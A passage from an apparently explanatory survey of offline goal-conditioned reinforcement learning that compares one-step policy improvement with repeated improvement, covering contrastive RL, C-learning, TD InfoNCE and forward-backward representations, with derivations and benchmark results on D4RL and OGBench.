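The bracket is the usual TD target, with the next action a′ drawn from the current actor π. The ratio comes from the penalty and lowers the value of any action that π takes more often than β did. Now define Q̃ = Q·π/β. In the average over next actions, the ratio cancels the actor's probabilities:

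Σ_{a′} π(a′ | s′) Q(s′, a′) = Σ_{a′} β(a′ | s′) Q̃(s′, a′)

The update therefore becomes Q̃ = r + γ E_β Q̃, which is the equation for the demonstrator's values, and Q̃ converges to Q^β. The penalised critic itself converges to Q^β·β/π. Averaging its logarithm over the actor's choices gives

E_π[log Q^β] − KL(π ‖ β)

This is the one-step objective with κ = 1. The critic keeps re-evaluating the actor, but the penalty cancels the effect of every change. In the two-room example, such a method would settle at a success rate of 0.643, while repeated improvement without the penalty reaches 1. A second version of the theorem covers goal-reaching with the average policy β. Its solution is β·Q, the policy that GCBC learns when the recorded futures match those of β.

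The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, positive rewards, exact TD targets and an actor that takes only actions β might take. It also assumes that training reaches equilibrium and that the critic uses a cross-entropy loss, whereas most practical methods use squared error. Alternating actor and critic updates did not converge in the paper's small test problems, so the experiments updated the critic with a moving average of recent policies. The result extends to weaker penalties, but only if some of the next actions in the TD targets come from β.

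On a grid of 25 cells that met the assumptions, the two methods produced almost identical action probabilities, with R² of at least 0.999, both where the penalty hurt and where it helped. Eysenbach, Geist and colleagues then tried ordinary CQL on a grid where a state with reward −10 lay next to one with reward +1. Random behaviour near the good state often ended in the bad one, so the one-step method moved away from both. CQL with a coefficient of 10 also moved away from both, while CQL with a small coefficient reached the reward. The one-step method matched CQL best at the moderate coefficient of 10 and less well when the penalty was very strong. In 100 random variations of the grid, the two usually agreed far more often than chance in the states where CQL departed from the optimal action.

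The evidence from larger tasks is weaker. On four simulated robot datasets, CQL's actions generally moved closer to the recorded ones during training, even without a penalty on the actor, but their squared distance from them remained about three times that of the one-step method. The theorem explains why the two kinds of method can behave alike when regularisation is strong, but it gives no reason to expect this when regularisation is weak.

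### Several actor moves against one critic

Choi and colleagues ask whether several small moves of the actor work better than one large one. They train a chain of K actors. The first stays close to the recorded actions, each later one stays close to its predecessor, and only the last acts in the environment. They divide a total step size T equally, so each actor gets T/K.

If the critic is fixed, splitting an exact KL-penalised step into several smaller ones doesn't change the final policy, because each step multiplies the policy by a power of Q and the exponents add. For example, two steps with κ = 1 give β·Q², the same policy as one step with κ = 0.5.

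With squared distance the outcome can change. Suppose an action consists of two numbers, x₁ and x₂, its score is −½(x₁² + 2x₂²), and the actor starts at (1, 1). Maximising the score minus the squared distance moved, divided by 2h, takes it to

( 1/(1 + h), 1/(1 + 2h) )

Two moves with h = 1 end at (1/4, 1/9). A single move reaches 1/4 in the first coordinate only with h = 3, which puts the second coordinate at 1/7 rather than 1/9. Two moves can therefore reach actions that no single move can, though these actions need not be better.

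Neither kind of chain replaces re-evaluating the policy. In the two-room example, GCBC succeeds with probability 0.643. Another move with κ = 1 against the same critic lowers this to 0.569. If the learner re-evaluates the policy before that move, the right-hand room's estimated value becomes 1, and the same move raises the success probability to 0.722.

Choi and colleagues tested their chains on nine locomotion datasets from D4RL, a standard collection for offline learning. A score of 100 is roughly expert level. The single-actor baseline is TD3+BC, which combines a TD critic with a squared-distance cloning term. The table gives average scores over the tested step sizes in each range.

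| Total step size T | 1 actor | 2 actors | 3 actors | 4 actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1.5 | 66.6 | 69.0 | 68.7 | 69.1 |
| 1.5 to 10 | 41.9 | 63.8 | 71.2 | 79.9 |
| 10 to 40 | 19.3 | 24.9 | 33.2 | 41.4 |

Longer chains of actors tolerated a much wider range of step sizes, but their advantage shrinks once each method can use a suitable step size. When Choi and colleagues chose T on two types of robot and tested on the third, a chain of four actors averaged 78.4 and a single actor averaged 74.8. The chain did worse than the single actor on one of the three types.

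The comparison also changes the critic. In a chain, TD3+BC's critic bootstraps from the first actor, whose step is only T/K, so a longer chain keeps the critic's targets closer to the data. In the middle range, the last of four actors scored 9.1 points more than the first, but the 95% interval runs from −5.4 to 23.6.

A control experiment isolated the effect of moving the reference point. Both versions used four actors, but one kept every later actor close to the first actor instead of to its predecessor. Moving the reference changed the average score by −0.7 points, with an interval from −10.6 to 8.1. Across tasks, the effect ranged from a loss of 32.8 points to a gain of 24.9.

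Contrastive reinforcement learning is closer to the tests with IQL, a method whose value estimates do not depend on the actor. In those tests, longer chains of weighted-cloning actors helped on one dataset with mixed-quality behaviour. On two expert datasets, they collapsed at a step size where a single actor still did well.

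## One step compared with imitation and with repeated steps in offline experiments

In experiments, one improvement step usually beats imitation when the recorded trajectories reach the kind of goals used for testing, but it can do worse when they don't. How it compares with methods that improve their policy repeatedly depends on the dataset and on how well each method handles estimation errors.

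### The AntMaze tasks

In 2022, Eysenbach and colleagues tested the offline method on six AntMaze datasets from D4RL, in which a simulated four-legged robot must walk through a maze to a goal. The robot had walked between hand-picked places in the "play" datasets and between random places in the "diverse" datasets. The table gives success rates in percent. The contrastive version uses five critics and the cloning term.

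| Dataset | Plain cloning | GCBC | Contrastive | IQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-shaped maze | 54.6 | 65.4 | 79.8 | 87.5 |
| U-shaped maze, diverse | 45.6 | 60.9 | 77.6 | 62.2 |
| Medium maze, play | 0.0 | 58.1 | 72.6 | 71.2 |
| Medium maze, diverse | 0.0 | 67.3 | 71.5 | 70.0 |
| Large maze, play | 0.0 | 32.4 | 48.6 | 39.6 |
| Large maze, diverse | 0.0 | 36.9 | 54.1 | 47.5 |

Plain cloning ignores the goal and never reached it in the medium and large mazes. GCBC did far better, and contrastive reinforcement learning beat GCBC on all six datasets, by a median of 15 points. This margin is the best estimate of what the critic adds, because both methods imitate recorded actions with the same kind of goal labels, but only contrastive reinforcement learning also uses a critic. However, Eysenbach and colleagues took the GCBC scores from an earlier paper that used different code, which may account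 for part of the margin.

Contrastive reinforcement learning also beat IQL (implicit Q-learning) on five of the six datasets. IQL uses TD learning on recorded time steps and gives extra weight to outcomes better than expected. Over many updates, its estimates move from the demonstrator's values towards those of the best policy the data support, so it makes more than one step of policy improvement.

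However, the IQL scores came from runs without goal relabelling. IQL learned only from the reward for the test goal, whereas contrastive reinforcement learning learned from every state the robot reached. The difference in scores could therefore be due more to the amount of training signal than to the number of improvement steps.

Park and colleagues later removed this handicap by adding goal relabelling to IQL, a version called GCIQL. On the two large-maze datasets, GCIQL scored 64 with the diverse data and 55 with the play data, compared with 79 and 74 for contrastive reinforcement learning and 41 and 39 for GCBC. The lack of relabelling therefore did not explain the lead over IQL, and the margin over GCBC was more than twice as large as in the original comparison.

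These tasks suit a one-step method, though. Park and colleagues point out that the D4RL mazes do not test stitching and that most papers that used them tested a single goal.

### OGBench

OGBench, their own benchmark, separates the two situations. Some of its maze datasets contain long trips between random destinations, which cover complete routes. The stitching datasets contain only short trips, which an agent has to join to form a complete route.

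Besides GCBC and GCIQL, the experiments included three methods that aim at optimal values. GCIVL resembles GCIQL but learns the values of states, not of state-action pairs. QRL learns a distance between states that always obeys the triangle inequality, so a detour through a waypoint is never shorter than the direct distance. HIQL uses GCIVL's value function to train two policies, one that picks a nearby subgoal and one that picks the action to reach it.

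The table gives average success rates in percent over five test goals and eight training runs.

| Maze and data | GCBC | GCIVL | GCIQL | QRL | Contrastive | HIQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, medium, complete routes | 29 | 72 | 71 | 88 | 95 | 96 |
| Ant, medium, stitching | 45 | 44 | 29 | 59 | 53 | 94 |
| Ant, large, complete routes | 24 | 16 | 34 | 75 | 83 | 91 |
| Ant, large, stitching | 3 | 18 | 7 | 18 | 11 | 67 |
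| Humanoid, medium, complete routes | 8 | 24 | 27 | 21 | 60 | 89 |
| Humanoid, medium, stitching | 29 | 12 | 12 | 18 | 36 | 88 |
| Point, medium, complete routes | 9 | 63 | 53 | 82 | 29 | 79 |
| Point, medium, stitching | 23 | 70 | 21 | 80 | 0 | 74 |

Contrastive reinforcement learning scored highest among the methods without subgoals for both walking robots when the data contained complete routes. It beat GCBC on 12 of the 13 complete-route datasets with state inputs and scored one point lower on the other. On the 13 corresponding stitching datasets, it beat GCBC on three, tied on four and scored lower on six.

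A likely reason for the losses is that no recorded trajectory connects the start to a distant goal. The critic's scores for that goal are then extrapolated, and an actor trained to maximise them learns from their errors. GCBC must also generalise to goals it has not seen from that start, but it is trained to imitate the recorded actions, not to choose actions with high scores.

Park and colleagues conclude that methods which fit optimal values stitch better than one-step methods. The clearest evidence comes from the point-mass maze, where moving is easy and only the route matters. When the short trips replaced the long ones, QRL's score fell only from 82 to 80, while that of contrastive reinforcement learning fell from 29 to 0.

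The ant results are harder to interpret. In the large maze, GCIQL and QRL also lost most of their success on the stitching data. HIQL still scored 67, but GCIVL, which learns the same value function without choosing subgoals, scored only 18. The subgoals therefore account for most of HIQL's advantage. A method designed to learn optimal values can still fail if it cannot estimate them accurately over long distances or turn them into good actions.

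Contrastive reinforcement learning performs unusually well with camera images. On the complete routes of the large ant maze, it scored 83 with state inputs and 84 with images. Switching to images lowered GCIQL's score from 34 to 4, QRL's from 75 to 0, and HIQL's from 91 to 53, which put HIQL below contrastive reinforcement learning. On the stitching version with images, HIQL scored higher, with 28 against 11.

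Results on robot-arm tasks show the opposite pattern from the ant mazes. GCIQL moved a single block to its target in 68% of tests, contrastive reinforcement learning in 19% and GCBC in 6%. In a puzzle with nine buttons, where each press also switches the neighbouring lights, GCIQL succeeded 95% of the time and contrastive reinforcement learning 3%. But GCIVL succeeded only 6% of the time and HIQL 12%, so taking many steps instead of one cannot by itself explain GCIQL's result.

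### Newer results on the same benchmark

Two papers from 2026 improve on these scores in ways relevant to the number of policy improvement steps. *Three Steps at a Time* (2026) trains contrastive reinforcement learning on sequences of three actions, which raised its success rate by 31.7% on manipulation tasks and by 69.4% on noisy and exploratory data. The manipulation gain starts from low success rates, since the ordinary version scored at most 19% on each state-based manipulation task in Park and colleagues' tests.

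A single improvement step can achieve more when it chooses among longer action sequences. The value of a three-action sequence assumes that the demonstrator takes over only after the third action. In the two-room example, the sequence "go right, then choose x" has a value of 1, while going right alone has a value of 0.2. One improvement step over sequences would therefore find the best route. This may explain part of the gain, but better representations could also explain it.

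Jeon and Lee (2026), in *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL*, start from the recorded behaviour and then go beyond it. Their method, DCRL, takes a recorded segment from s to g, cuts it in half at a state w, and keeps halving until each piece is one time step long. It sets the value of a single time step to γ and then works back up with

V(s, g) = V(s, w) V(w, g)

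The value of a segment is thus γ raised to the number of steps the demonstrator took. A segment of 3,000 steps needs 12 rounds of halving, while ordinary TD learning may have to pass information back one step at a time.

On its own, this procedure would learn only the lengths of the recorded routes. A second objective therefore pulls the value of a state and action towards γ^n times the value n steps later on the same trajectory, using goals from anywhere in the dataset. It weights underestimates more heavily than overestimates, which favours short routes and lets DCRL join different trajectories.

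On the five hardest long-distance OGBench tasks, DCRL averaged 64, compared with 55 for the best earlier method. Removing either objective lowered its performance. Jeon and Lee also tried the same optimistic weighting on the recorded segments, but DCRL worked best when errors in both directions counted equally on those segments. So accurate values for recorded behaviour can be a good starting point for a method that needs more than one improvement step.

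### Contrastive reinforcement learning on a real robot

Zheng, Eysenbach and colleagues (2023), in *Stabilizing Contrastive RL*, trained a real robot arm on about 20,000 existing demonstrations of household tasks. The arm received a camera image of the current scene and another of the desired result. At test time, the objects were in positions that did not appear in the training data.

All the methods performed similarly on the easiest task, reaching for a toy eggplant. On two harder tasks, moving a spoon and pushing a can, the contrastive method succeeded 60% of the time, while GCBC and a goal-conditioned version of IQL made no progress. Each rate comes from ten attempts, so a 60% success rate is compatible with a true rate of about 26% to 88%, and the size of the advantage is uncertain.

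These results required several changes to the networks and training, which were first tested in simulation. Training used batches of 2,048 examples, normalised activity within each layer, and randomly cropped images. The networks' final layers also started with weights of at most 10⁻¹², so that all states initially had nearly identical representations. On a simulated drawer task, this raised success from 33% to 82%. A small image network reached 81%, compared with 28% for a much larger one that overfitted the data.

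The improved method matched or beat the other methods on four of the five simulated manipulation tasks. It did worse than GCBC and IQL on the fifth, where a block hid the drawer handle from the camera.

These results are good evidence for contrastive critics, but not for a single improvement step. Zheng and colleagues used a TD version of the critic, which learns partly from its own estimate at the next state. They sampled the next action for that estimate from the current actor, so the critic estimated the values of the new policy and the method could improve the policy repeatedly. This difference from the Monte Carlo critic is important because none of the simulated training trajectories completed a whole test task.

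### One step, five steps and continuous updating

The cleanest comparison varies only the number of improvement steps. Brandfonbrener and colleagues did this with the three schemes described earlier: one step, five steps, and continuous updating. All three used TD learning, the same networks and the same KL penalty on departures from the demonstrator.

The tasks were not goal-reaching tasks. Three simulated robots, HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Hopper, earned ordinary rewards for moving.

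The "medium" data come from a partly trained policy, "medium-expert" data add trajectories from an expert, and "random" data come from random actions. A score of 100 is roughly expert level. Each score is an average over ten training runs.

| Robot and data | One step | Five steps | Continuous updating |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 55.6 | 40.8 | 47.4 |
| Walker2d, medium | 85.6 | 75.9 | 75.4 |
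| Hopper, medium | 83.3 | 53.0 | 54.2 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 93.5 | 93.6 | 93.6 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 110.9 | 76.3 | 108.2 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 102.1 | 101.3 | 82.7 |
| HalfCheetah, random | 6.9 | 13.7 | 16.3 |
| Walker2d, random | 6.1 | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| Hopper, random | 7.8 | 15.4 | 9.7 |

On the medium data, one step averaged 74.8, five steps 56.6 and continuous updating 59.0. One step also had the best average on the medium-expert data. Repeated improvement scored best on the random data for two of the three robots, though all scores on that data were low.

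Brandfonbrener and colleagues also compared three one-step variants with the best published results from methods that update continuously. At least one variant did better on 10 of 16 datasets. The variants again trailed by the most on random data, where the best of them scored 6.9 with HalfCheetah and the best published method scored 35.4.

The strength of the penalty, or the equivalent setting, was chosen from six values by running the trained policies in the simulator, which a learner with no access to the environment could not do. One-step methods have an advantage when this setting is hard to choose, because their performance changed less with it. The performance of the continuously updated version often improved at first and then collapsed unless the penalty was strong.

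### Why repeated steps can make a policy worse

Brandfonbrener and colleagues identify two causes of these collapses, one of which is distribution shift. As the policy moves away from the demonstrator's, fewer of the recorded examples are relevant to it.

To measure this effect, they took policies from different points in training and, for each one, trained a critic from scratch on a separate dataset from the same demonstrator. They then compared the critics' estimates with the returns the policies earned in the simulator. The squared error tended to grow with the policy's KL divergence from the demonstrator and generally rose during training.

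A strong penalty prevents this by keeping the policy close to the demonstrator. But the demonstrator's values are then about as useful as the new policy's, so estimating values again for the new policy gains little. All three schemes performed similarly with strong penalties.

The other cause is that repeated steps exploit the same errors again and again. Let ε(s, a) be the error that the dataset introduces into the TD equation at a state and action:

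Q̂^π(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[ Q̂^π(s′, a′) ] + ε(s, a)

Here Q̂ is the estimated value, and a′ comes from π. Brandfonbrener and colleagues assume for simplicity that ε is the same for every policy, which is plausible because the learner keeps using the same data. Substituting the equation into itself, as in the proof of the policy-improvement theorem, gives

Q̂^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) + E_π[ Σ_t γ^t ε(s_t, a_t) ]

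The errors act like a false reward added to the real one. Each improvement step changes the policy to increase the total of the two, and the next evaluation adds up the false reward that the new policy would collect.

Suppose that γ = 0.9 and the data make one useless place look better than it is by 0.2 per time step. If the demonstrator spends 5% of the discounted time there, the error adds only 0.1 to the estimated value of their behaviour. For a policy that goes there and stays, the error adds 0.2/(1 − 0.9) = 2. The estimated value can therefore rise with every improvement step while the real performance falls.

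A control experiment separated this effect from distribution shift. The critics used during training consistently overestimated the values of the policies trained on them. Critics trained separately on fresh data also made large errors, but without the same bias towards overestimation. Scarce data alone would make estimates noisy in both directions, so the consistent overestimation comes from reusing the same data and critic.

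Contrastive reinforcement learning with a Monte Carlo critic avoids this build-up, because the critic never trains on the actor's choices.

### One-step forward-backward representations

*Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach, February 2026) compares the original and one-step versions of a different kind of method, forward-backward representation learning. This method prepares an agent for any reward, including rewards it learns about only after training.

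The original method trains two networks, F and B, so that

F(s, a, z)·B(s_f, a_f) ≈ M(s_f, a_f | s, a, z) / ρ(s_f, a_f)

M is the discounted occupancy of future states and actions under a policy labelled by the vector z, and ρ is how common each state-action pair is in the data. A contrastive critic learns the logarithm of the ratio M/ρ, except that its ratio leaves out the future action.

When a user supplies a reward r, the agent computes z_r as the average of B(s_f, a_f) r(s_f, a_f) over the data. The Q-value of the policy labelled z_r is the reward averaged over M, and substituting the approximation gives

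Q(s, a) ≈ F(s, a, z_r)·z_r

The agent takes the action with the highest value. It therefore needs no further training for a new reward.

F is hard to train because its targets depend on the next actions of the policy labelled z, and that policy uses F to choose its actions. Every change to F therefore changes the policy, and with it the occupancy that F is supposed to represent.

The one-step version always uses the behaviour policy's occupancy. F no longer takes z as an input, and the next action in each training target comes from the dataset, so F and B have a fixed target. The actor still takes z, so it can pursue different rewards, but for each reward it makes only one improvement step over the behaviour policy. Its objective again includes a cloning term if actions are continuous.

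Zheng and colleagues checked convergence on a problem with three states and three actions, where the correct values are easy to calculate. In the first state, one action keeps the agent there and the others lead to the other two states, which it can never leave. After 100,000 gradient updates, the original method still had an error of about 0.04 in the occupancy ratio, and its policy differed from the optimal one. The one-step version's errors fell below 10⁻⁷ within 40,000 updates.

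This shows that the one-step version is easier to train, but it only has to represent one fixed policy, whereas the original is meant to represent optimal behaviour for every reward. Low error on the demonstrator's values does not mean that the resulting actions are optimal. Zheng and colleagues also show that a standard convergence proof fails for the original method, but they leave open whether it converges in general.

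Experiments compare the two versions on ten groups of tasks. The first four groups come from ExORL, a collection of exploratory data, and are scored by reward. The other six come from OGBench and are scored by the percentage of successful attempts.

| Tasks | Original | One-step | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 400 | 379 | −21 |
| Cheetah | 271 | 378 | +107 |
| Quadruped | 246 | 645 | +399 |
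| Jaco arm | 10 | 22 | +12 |
| Ant, large maze | 25 | 30 | +5 |
| Ant, maze with teleporters | 16 | 11 | −5 |
| Single block | 2 | 3 | +1 |
| Several household objects | 6 | 8 | +2 |
| Single block, images | 12 | 14 | +2 |
| Household objects, images | 13 | 16 | +3 |

The one-step version scored higher on eight of the ten, although several of the differences are small compared with the variation between training runs. Zheng and colleagues report an average improvement of 24% in one place and a factor of 1.4 in another. The ten ratios in the table average 1.43, but the average drops to 1.18 without the quadruped and the Jaco arm.

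The large gains suggest that difficulties in training can hurt performance more than the extra improvement steps help it, but they don't show that one exact step beats several exact steps. Zheng and colleagues note that their policies may be suboptimal where reaching the optimum requires more than one step.

The one-step version was weakest at reaching goals. On the single-block task with state inputs, it succeeded 3% of the time, while HILP, a method that learns distances between states, reached 30%. Zheng and colleagues suspect that rewarding only one goal state makes z_r depend on the representation of that state alone. A contrastive critic does not rely on a reward in this way because it trains directly on pairs of actions and goals.

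### Which datasets favour one step

A fairly competent demonstrator helps a one-step method because its value function already favours good states, and most of its data covers states that a better policy would also visit. Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested this by mixing random and medium HalfCheetah data in different proportions. Continuous updating performed better on purely random data, but adding surprisingly few medium trajectories was enough for one step to outperform it.

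A 15 × 15 grid world shows why coverage matters. One corner gives a reward of 1, while the cells along two walls give noisy rewards that average −0.5. Some of those bad cells look good by chance in 100 recorded trajectories. When the demonstrator moved optimally 20% of the time and at random otherwise, one step of policy improvement often beat several, because later steps led the agent towards the overrated cells.

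Brandfonbrener and colleagues then replaced the demonstrator's optimal moves with moves towards the bad walls. The demonstrator visited the noisy cells more often, so the data gave better estimates of their rewards. It also rarely reached the good corner, so the corner's value faded quickly with distance. With this data, several steps of policy improvement did far better than one.

OGBench's exploratory ant data, recorded while the robot wandered at random, show a similar weakness. In the medium maze, contrastive reinforcement learning reached 3%, compared with 13% for GCIQL, 19% for GCIVL and 37% for HIQL. This is consistent with one exact step being optimal for the random walker. Under random behaviour, the values of good and bad actions often differ only slightly, so estimation errors can easily hide the difference.

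One step of policy improvement also suits good but narrow data, provided something keeps the agent from trying unfamiliar actions. Chan, Evripidou and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Hybrid Offline Reinforcement Learning with Online Action Selection*, used 100 recorded start-ups of a simulated chemical reactor. The coolant temperature stayed between 340.1 and 344.4 kelvin in all of them, although the controller could set it anywhere from 280 to 400. A Monte Carlo critic estimated the return from taking each action and then following the usual operating practice. The controller subtracted three times the critic's uncertainty from each estimate before choosing an action.

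The median return was 13,464, compared with an average of 10,414 in the recordings, and none of the 15 test runs failed. Without the deduction for uncertainty, 13 of the 15 failed. Chan and colleagues explain that a controller making this choice at every state can combine good actions from different recorded runs and so do better than any one of them.

A Monte Carlo critic can also have an advantage when the environment is random. One OGBench maze contains teleporters that send the ant to a random exit, and one of the three exits is a dead end. A method that learns only the values of states can treat a lucky exit as the result of a good decision, whereas Monte Carlo estimates average over lucky and unlucky exits. With complete-route data, HIQL scored 91 in the ordinary large maze but only 42 in the teleporter maze of the same size, and QRL fell from 75 to 35. Contrastive reinforcement learning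 fell from 83 to 53, but still had the best score of the six methods in the teleporter maze.

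## Further improvement from the same data: bootstrapped critics and generalisation

A Monte Carlo critic evaluates the demonstrator because its positive examples are future states that the demonstrator reached. A second improvement step needs examples of future states that the new actor would reach, but an offline learner cannot run the actor to collect them. It can construct them by bootstrapping from single recorded time steps, or rely on the network to generalise to routes that are not in the data.

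### C-learning: futures built from single time steps

Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2020), in *C-Learning*, worked out how to construct them. The look-ahead time is one step with probability 1 − γ and longer with probability γ. After one step, the agent is in the next state s′, which the recording contains and which does not depend on later choices. After more steps, it is in some state that follows s′ and the actor's next action a′. The discounted state occupancy of the actor's policy π therefore satisfies

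p^π(g | s, a) = (1 − γ) p(s′ = g | s, a) + γ E[ p^π(g | s′, a′) ]

The recording supplies s′, and the actor supplies a′, which it chooses in pursuit of g. Nobody recorded what the actor would do after a′, so the learner cannot draw an example from the last term. Instead, it draws a random state g from the data and counts it as a positive example with weight

w = p^π(g | s′, a′) / p(g)

States that are likely to follow a′ thus count for more. A contrastive critic estimates exactly this ratio, so the learner can use its own current estimate, w = exp f(s′, a′, g). Training maximises

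(1 − γ) log σ(f(s, a, s′)) + γ w log σ(f(s, a, g)) + log(1 − σ(f(s, a, g)))

The next state is a positive example, while the random state is both a negative example and a weighted positive one. The learner treats w as a fixed number when it computes the gradient. Setting the derivative to zero, as for the Monte Carlo critic, gives

exp f(s, a, g) = (1 − γ) p(s′ = g | s, a) / p(g) + γ E[ exp f(s′, a′, g) ]

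This is the TD equation for the actor's Q-value, with both sides divided by p(g). The behaviour policy β still determines which states and actions the critic trains on and how common each goal is, but the actor now chooses every action after the first.

The critic also stops mixing behaviour aimed at different goals, because a′ is the action the actor takes when given goal g. In the delivery-robot example, a Monte Carlo critic undervalued the junction because half of the recorded trips through it were heading for the other room. C-learning would give the junction its full value for reaching g1, since an actor given that goal turns left there.

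The learner alternates small updates to the critic and the actor. Each change in the actor changes a′, which changes the values the critic learns next, so the actor can keep improving. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine prove that this process converges to the optimal policy when there are finitely many states and actions.

### The two rooms again

In the two-room example, the better room, B, was on the right, but one step of policy improvement sent the agent left because the demonstrator seldom chose the winning action x in B.

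The demonstrator reached the goal on 35% of trips and stayed there, so the goal makes up about 35% of all future states. The table shows the ratios exp f that an exact critic would learn, again ignoring the discount.

| Action | Value under the demonstrator | Ratio | Value once the actor picks x in B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left from the start | 0.5 | 1.43 | 0.5 | 1.43 |
| Right from the start | 0.2 | 0.57 | 1 | 2.86 |
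| x in room B | 1 | 2.86 | 1 | 2.86 |
| y in room B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first improvement step teaches the actor to pick x in room B. When the learner next trains on a recorded move from the start into B, a′ is therefore x. Whenever the random state is the goal, that state counts as a positive example with weight 2.86. The ratio for going right rises from 0.57 to 2.86, which exceeds the ratio for going left, so the actor then goes right and always succeeds.

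In 1,000 recorded trips, about 500 enter room B and 100 of those continue to the goal. The second step needs only these transitions. The moves into B and the moves from B to the goal could even come from separate sets of recordings.

Experiments in a small continuous grid world fit this account. C-learning predicted future states about equally well with recorded and bootstrapped futures when the data came from the policy being evaluated, but the bootstrapped version was more accurate when the data came from a different policy.

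### TD InfoNCE

Zheng, Salakhutdinov and Eysenbach (2023), in *Contrastive Difference Predictive Coding*, applied the same idea to InfoNCE, the loss in which the critic picks the true future out of a line-up. Their version is called TD InfoNCE. For a line-up of random states g_j, let u_j be the share that the critic gives to g_j as the future of (s, a), and v_j its share as the future of (s′, a′):

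u_j = exp f(s, a, g_j) / Σ_i exp f(s, a, g_i)

v_j = exp f(s′, a′, g_j) / Σ_i exp f(s′, a′, g_i)

Training maximises

(1 − γ) log u_next + γ Σ_j v_j log u_j

In the first term, the critic has to pick out the next state s′ from a set of candidates. In the second, no single candidate is correct, and the critic learns to match the probabilities it would assign to the candidates one time step later. The critic also receives the commanded goal as an input, which the formulas omit.

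InfoNCE leaves a factor c(s, a) undetermined, which can change the ranking of actions. Here the factor cancels because it appears in both the numerator and denominator of each share. The actor also trains on these shares instead of raw scores, so the factor does not affect its ranking of actions either.

With finitely many states and exact averages, one complete optimisation of the loss replaces the estimated occupancy C with

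(1 − γ) p(s′ = g | s, a) + γ E[ C(s′, a′, g) ]

Each such round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so with repeated rounds the estimate converges to the occupancy of the current actor. With γ = 0.99, reducing the error tenfold can take about 230 rounds. These rounds only evaluate one policy, and improving it takes an additional step.

The largest reported advantage is in data efficiency. In a grid world with 125 states, TD InfoNCE needed 6,500 recorded transitions to match the accuracy that a Monte Carlo critic reached with ten million, about 1,500 times as many. C-learning needed 130 times as much data as TD InfoNCE. However, the next action a′ came from the recordings, so every method in this test was estimating the same random policy. A TD critic needs less data than a Monte Carlo critic because it can use what it has learned about the next state from other trajectories, while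 a Monte Carlo critic learns about a state only from the trajectories that passed through it.

Two other grid-world tests used the actor's own choices. In the first, the recorded trajectories crossed the grid in a Z shape, and the agent had to travel between places on the same edge that no single trajectory connected. TD InfoNCE succeeded by joining parts of different trajectories, and the Monte Carlo critic failed. In the second, 95% of the trajectories took a long path to the goal and 5% took a short one. TD InfoNCE found the short path, while the Monte Carlo version followed the long one.

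The Z-shaped test is the better evidence for additional improvement steps. If the long and short paths split once and never rejoin, an exact Monte Carlo critic should prefer the short one, because every trajectory that took it reached the goal sooner. The Monte Carlo critic's failure in that case may be due to scarce data on the short path.

On the AntMaze datasets, TD InfoNCE beat the Monte Carlo version by 5 to 14 points in the four U-shaped and medium mazes. In the two large mazes the scores were close, with TD InfoNCE 1.6 points lower in one and 1.5 points higher in the other. The Monte Carlo scores came from the original 2022 paper, so differences in network size may explain part of the gain.

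### The price of bootstrapping

A bootstrapped critic trains on its own predictions, so its targets change as it learns. TD InfoNCE computes the shares v_j with a target network, a slowly updated copy of the critic. Zheng, Salakhutdinov and Eysenbach list the added complexity and the extra settings to tune among the method's limitations.

The weights are another source of noise. If a goal makes up 0.1% of future states but is almost certain to follow a′, its weight in C-learning is close to 1,000, and it turns up in only one random draw in a thousand. Much of what the critic learns then comes from a few examples with very large weights. TD InfoNCE limits the weights by making them add up to one across the batch. But they still add up to one when none of the 256 candidates in a batch is likely to follow a′, and the critic then learns to predict the least unlikely one.

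The most serious problem for an offline learner is that a′ may be an action nobody took in s′, which exposes the critic to the compounding errors of repeated offline evaluation. The offline version of TD InfoNCE therefore keeps a cloning term, weighted 0.1 against 0.9 for the critic's term. Bootstrapping also cannot help if the recorded time steps are misleading, as in the windy corridor of Huang and colleagues.

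Recorded futures remain useful even when a learner can bootstrap. On two simulated tasks, pushing an object and opening a drawer, Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine got better results by combining the loss based on recorded futures with the bootstrapped loss than by using the bootstrapped loss alone.

### Can a Monte Carlo critic stitch?

Even a Monte Carlo critic might connect trajectories that share no states, because a neural network can give similar scores to similar states. Bortkiewicz and colleagues tested this with a puzzle simple enough that they could tell exactly what the agent had practised.

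The agent moves around a square grid, picking up boxes and putting them down to match a given arrangement. There are no walls, and the agent can undo any mistake because it lifts the boxes instead of pushing them. Three boxes on a 4 × 4 grid can form 560 arrangements, and eight on a 5 × 5 grid can form more than a million.

The Quarters task tests exact stitching. In training, all the boxes start in one quarter of the grid, and the agent has to move them to an adjacent quarter. In the test, it has to move them to the diagonally opposite quarter, which it could do by making two practised moves in a row. The Few-to-Many task tests generalised stitching. In training, some boxes are already in place at the start of each episode, and the agent has to move only the rest. In the test, it has to move all of them.

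Bortkiewicz and colleagues compared contrastive reinforcement learning with C-learning and with a deep Q-network (DQN), which learns Q-values from a reward for completing the arrangement. They tested Monte Carlo and TD versions of both C-learning and the DQN. The agent had no separate actor and chose higher-scoring actions more often, so the results reflect the critic alone.

On the Quarters task with one box, the TD version of the DQN did almost perfectly in both training and testing, while contrastive reinforcement learning and Monte Carlo C-learning did much worse in testing than in training. As the number of boxes grew, only the DQN kept any real success in testing, and with four boxes it too fell to zero.

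With several boxes, the agent fails when it takes one box straight to the final quarter while others are still on the way, because that arrangement never occurred in training. TD learning can join known routes, but it does not protect the agent in unfamiliar states.

The Few-to-Many task keeps the agent among familiar states, and the Monte Carlo critics did much better on it. With four boxes, contrastive reinforcement learning still performed well when tested on moving all four after training on moving only three. As more boxes started in place during training, every method's performance fell further between training and testing, and the DQN with TD learning generalised best. With three boxes, two of which the agent moved in training, every method except the Monte Carlo DQN generalised well. Bortkiewicz and colleagues attribute this exception to poor exploration.

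Larger critics also helped. The standard critic had two layers of 256 units, and the larger one had eight layers of 1,024 units with shortcut connections between them. Contrastive reinforcement learning, the Monte Carlo DQN and the TD version of C-learning gained the most. Network size made a considerably bigger difference than the choice between Monte Carlo and TD learning.

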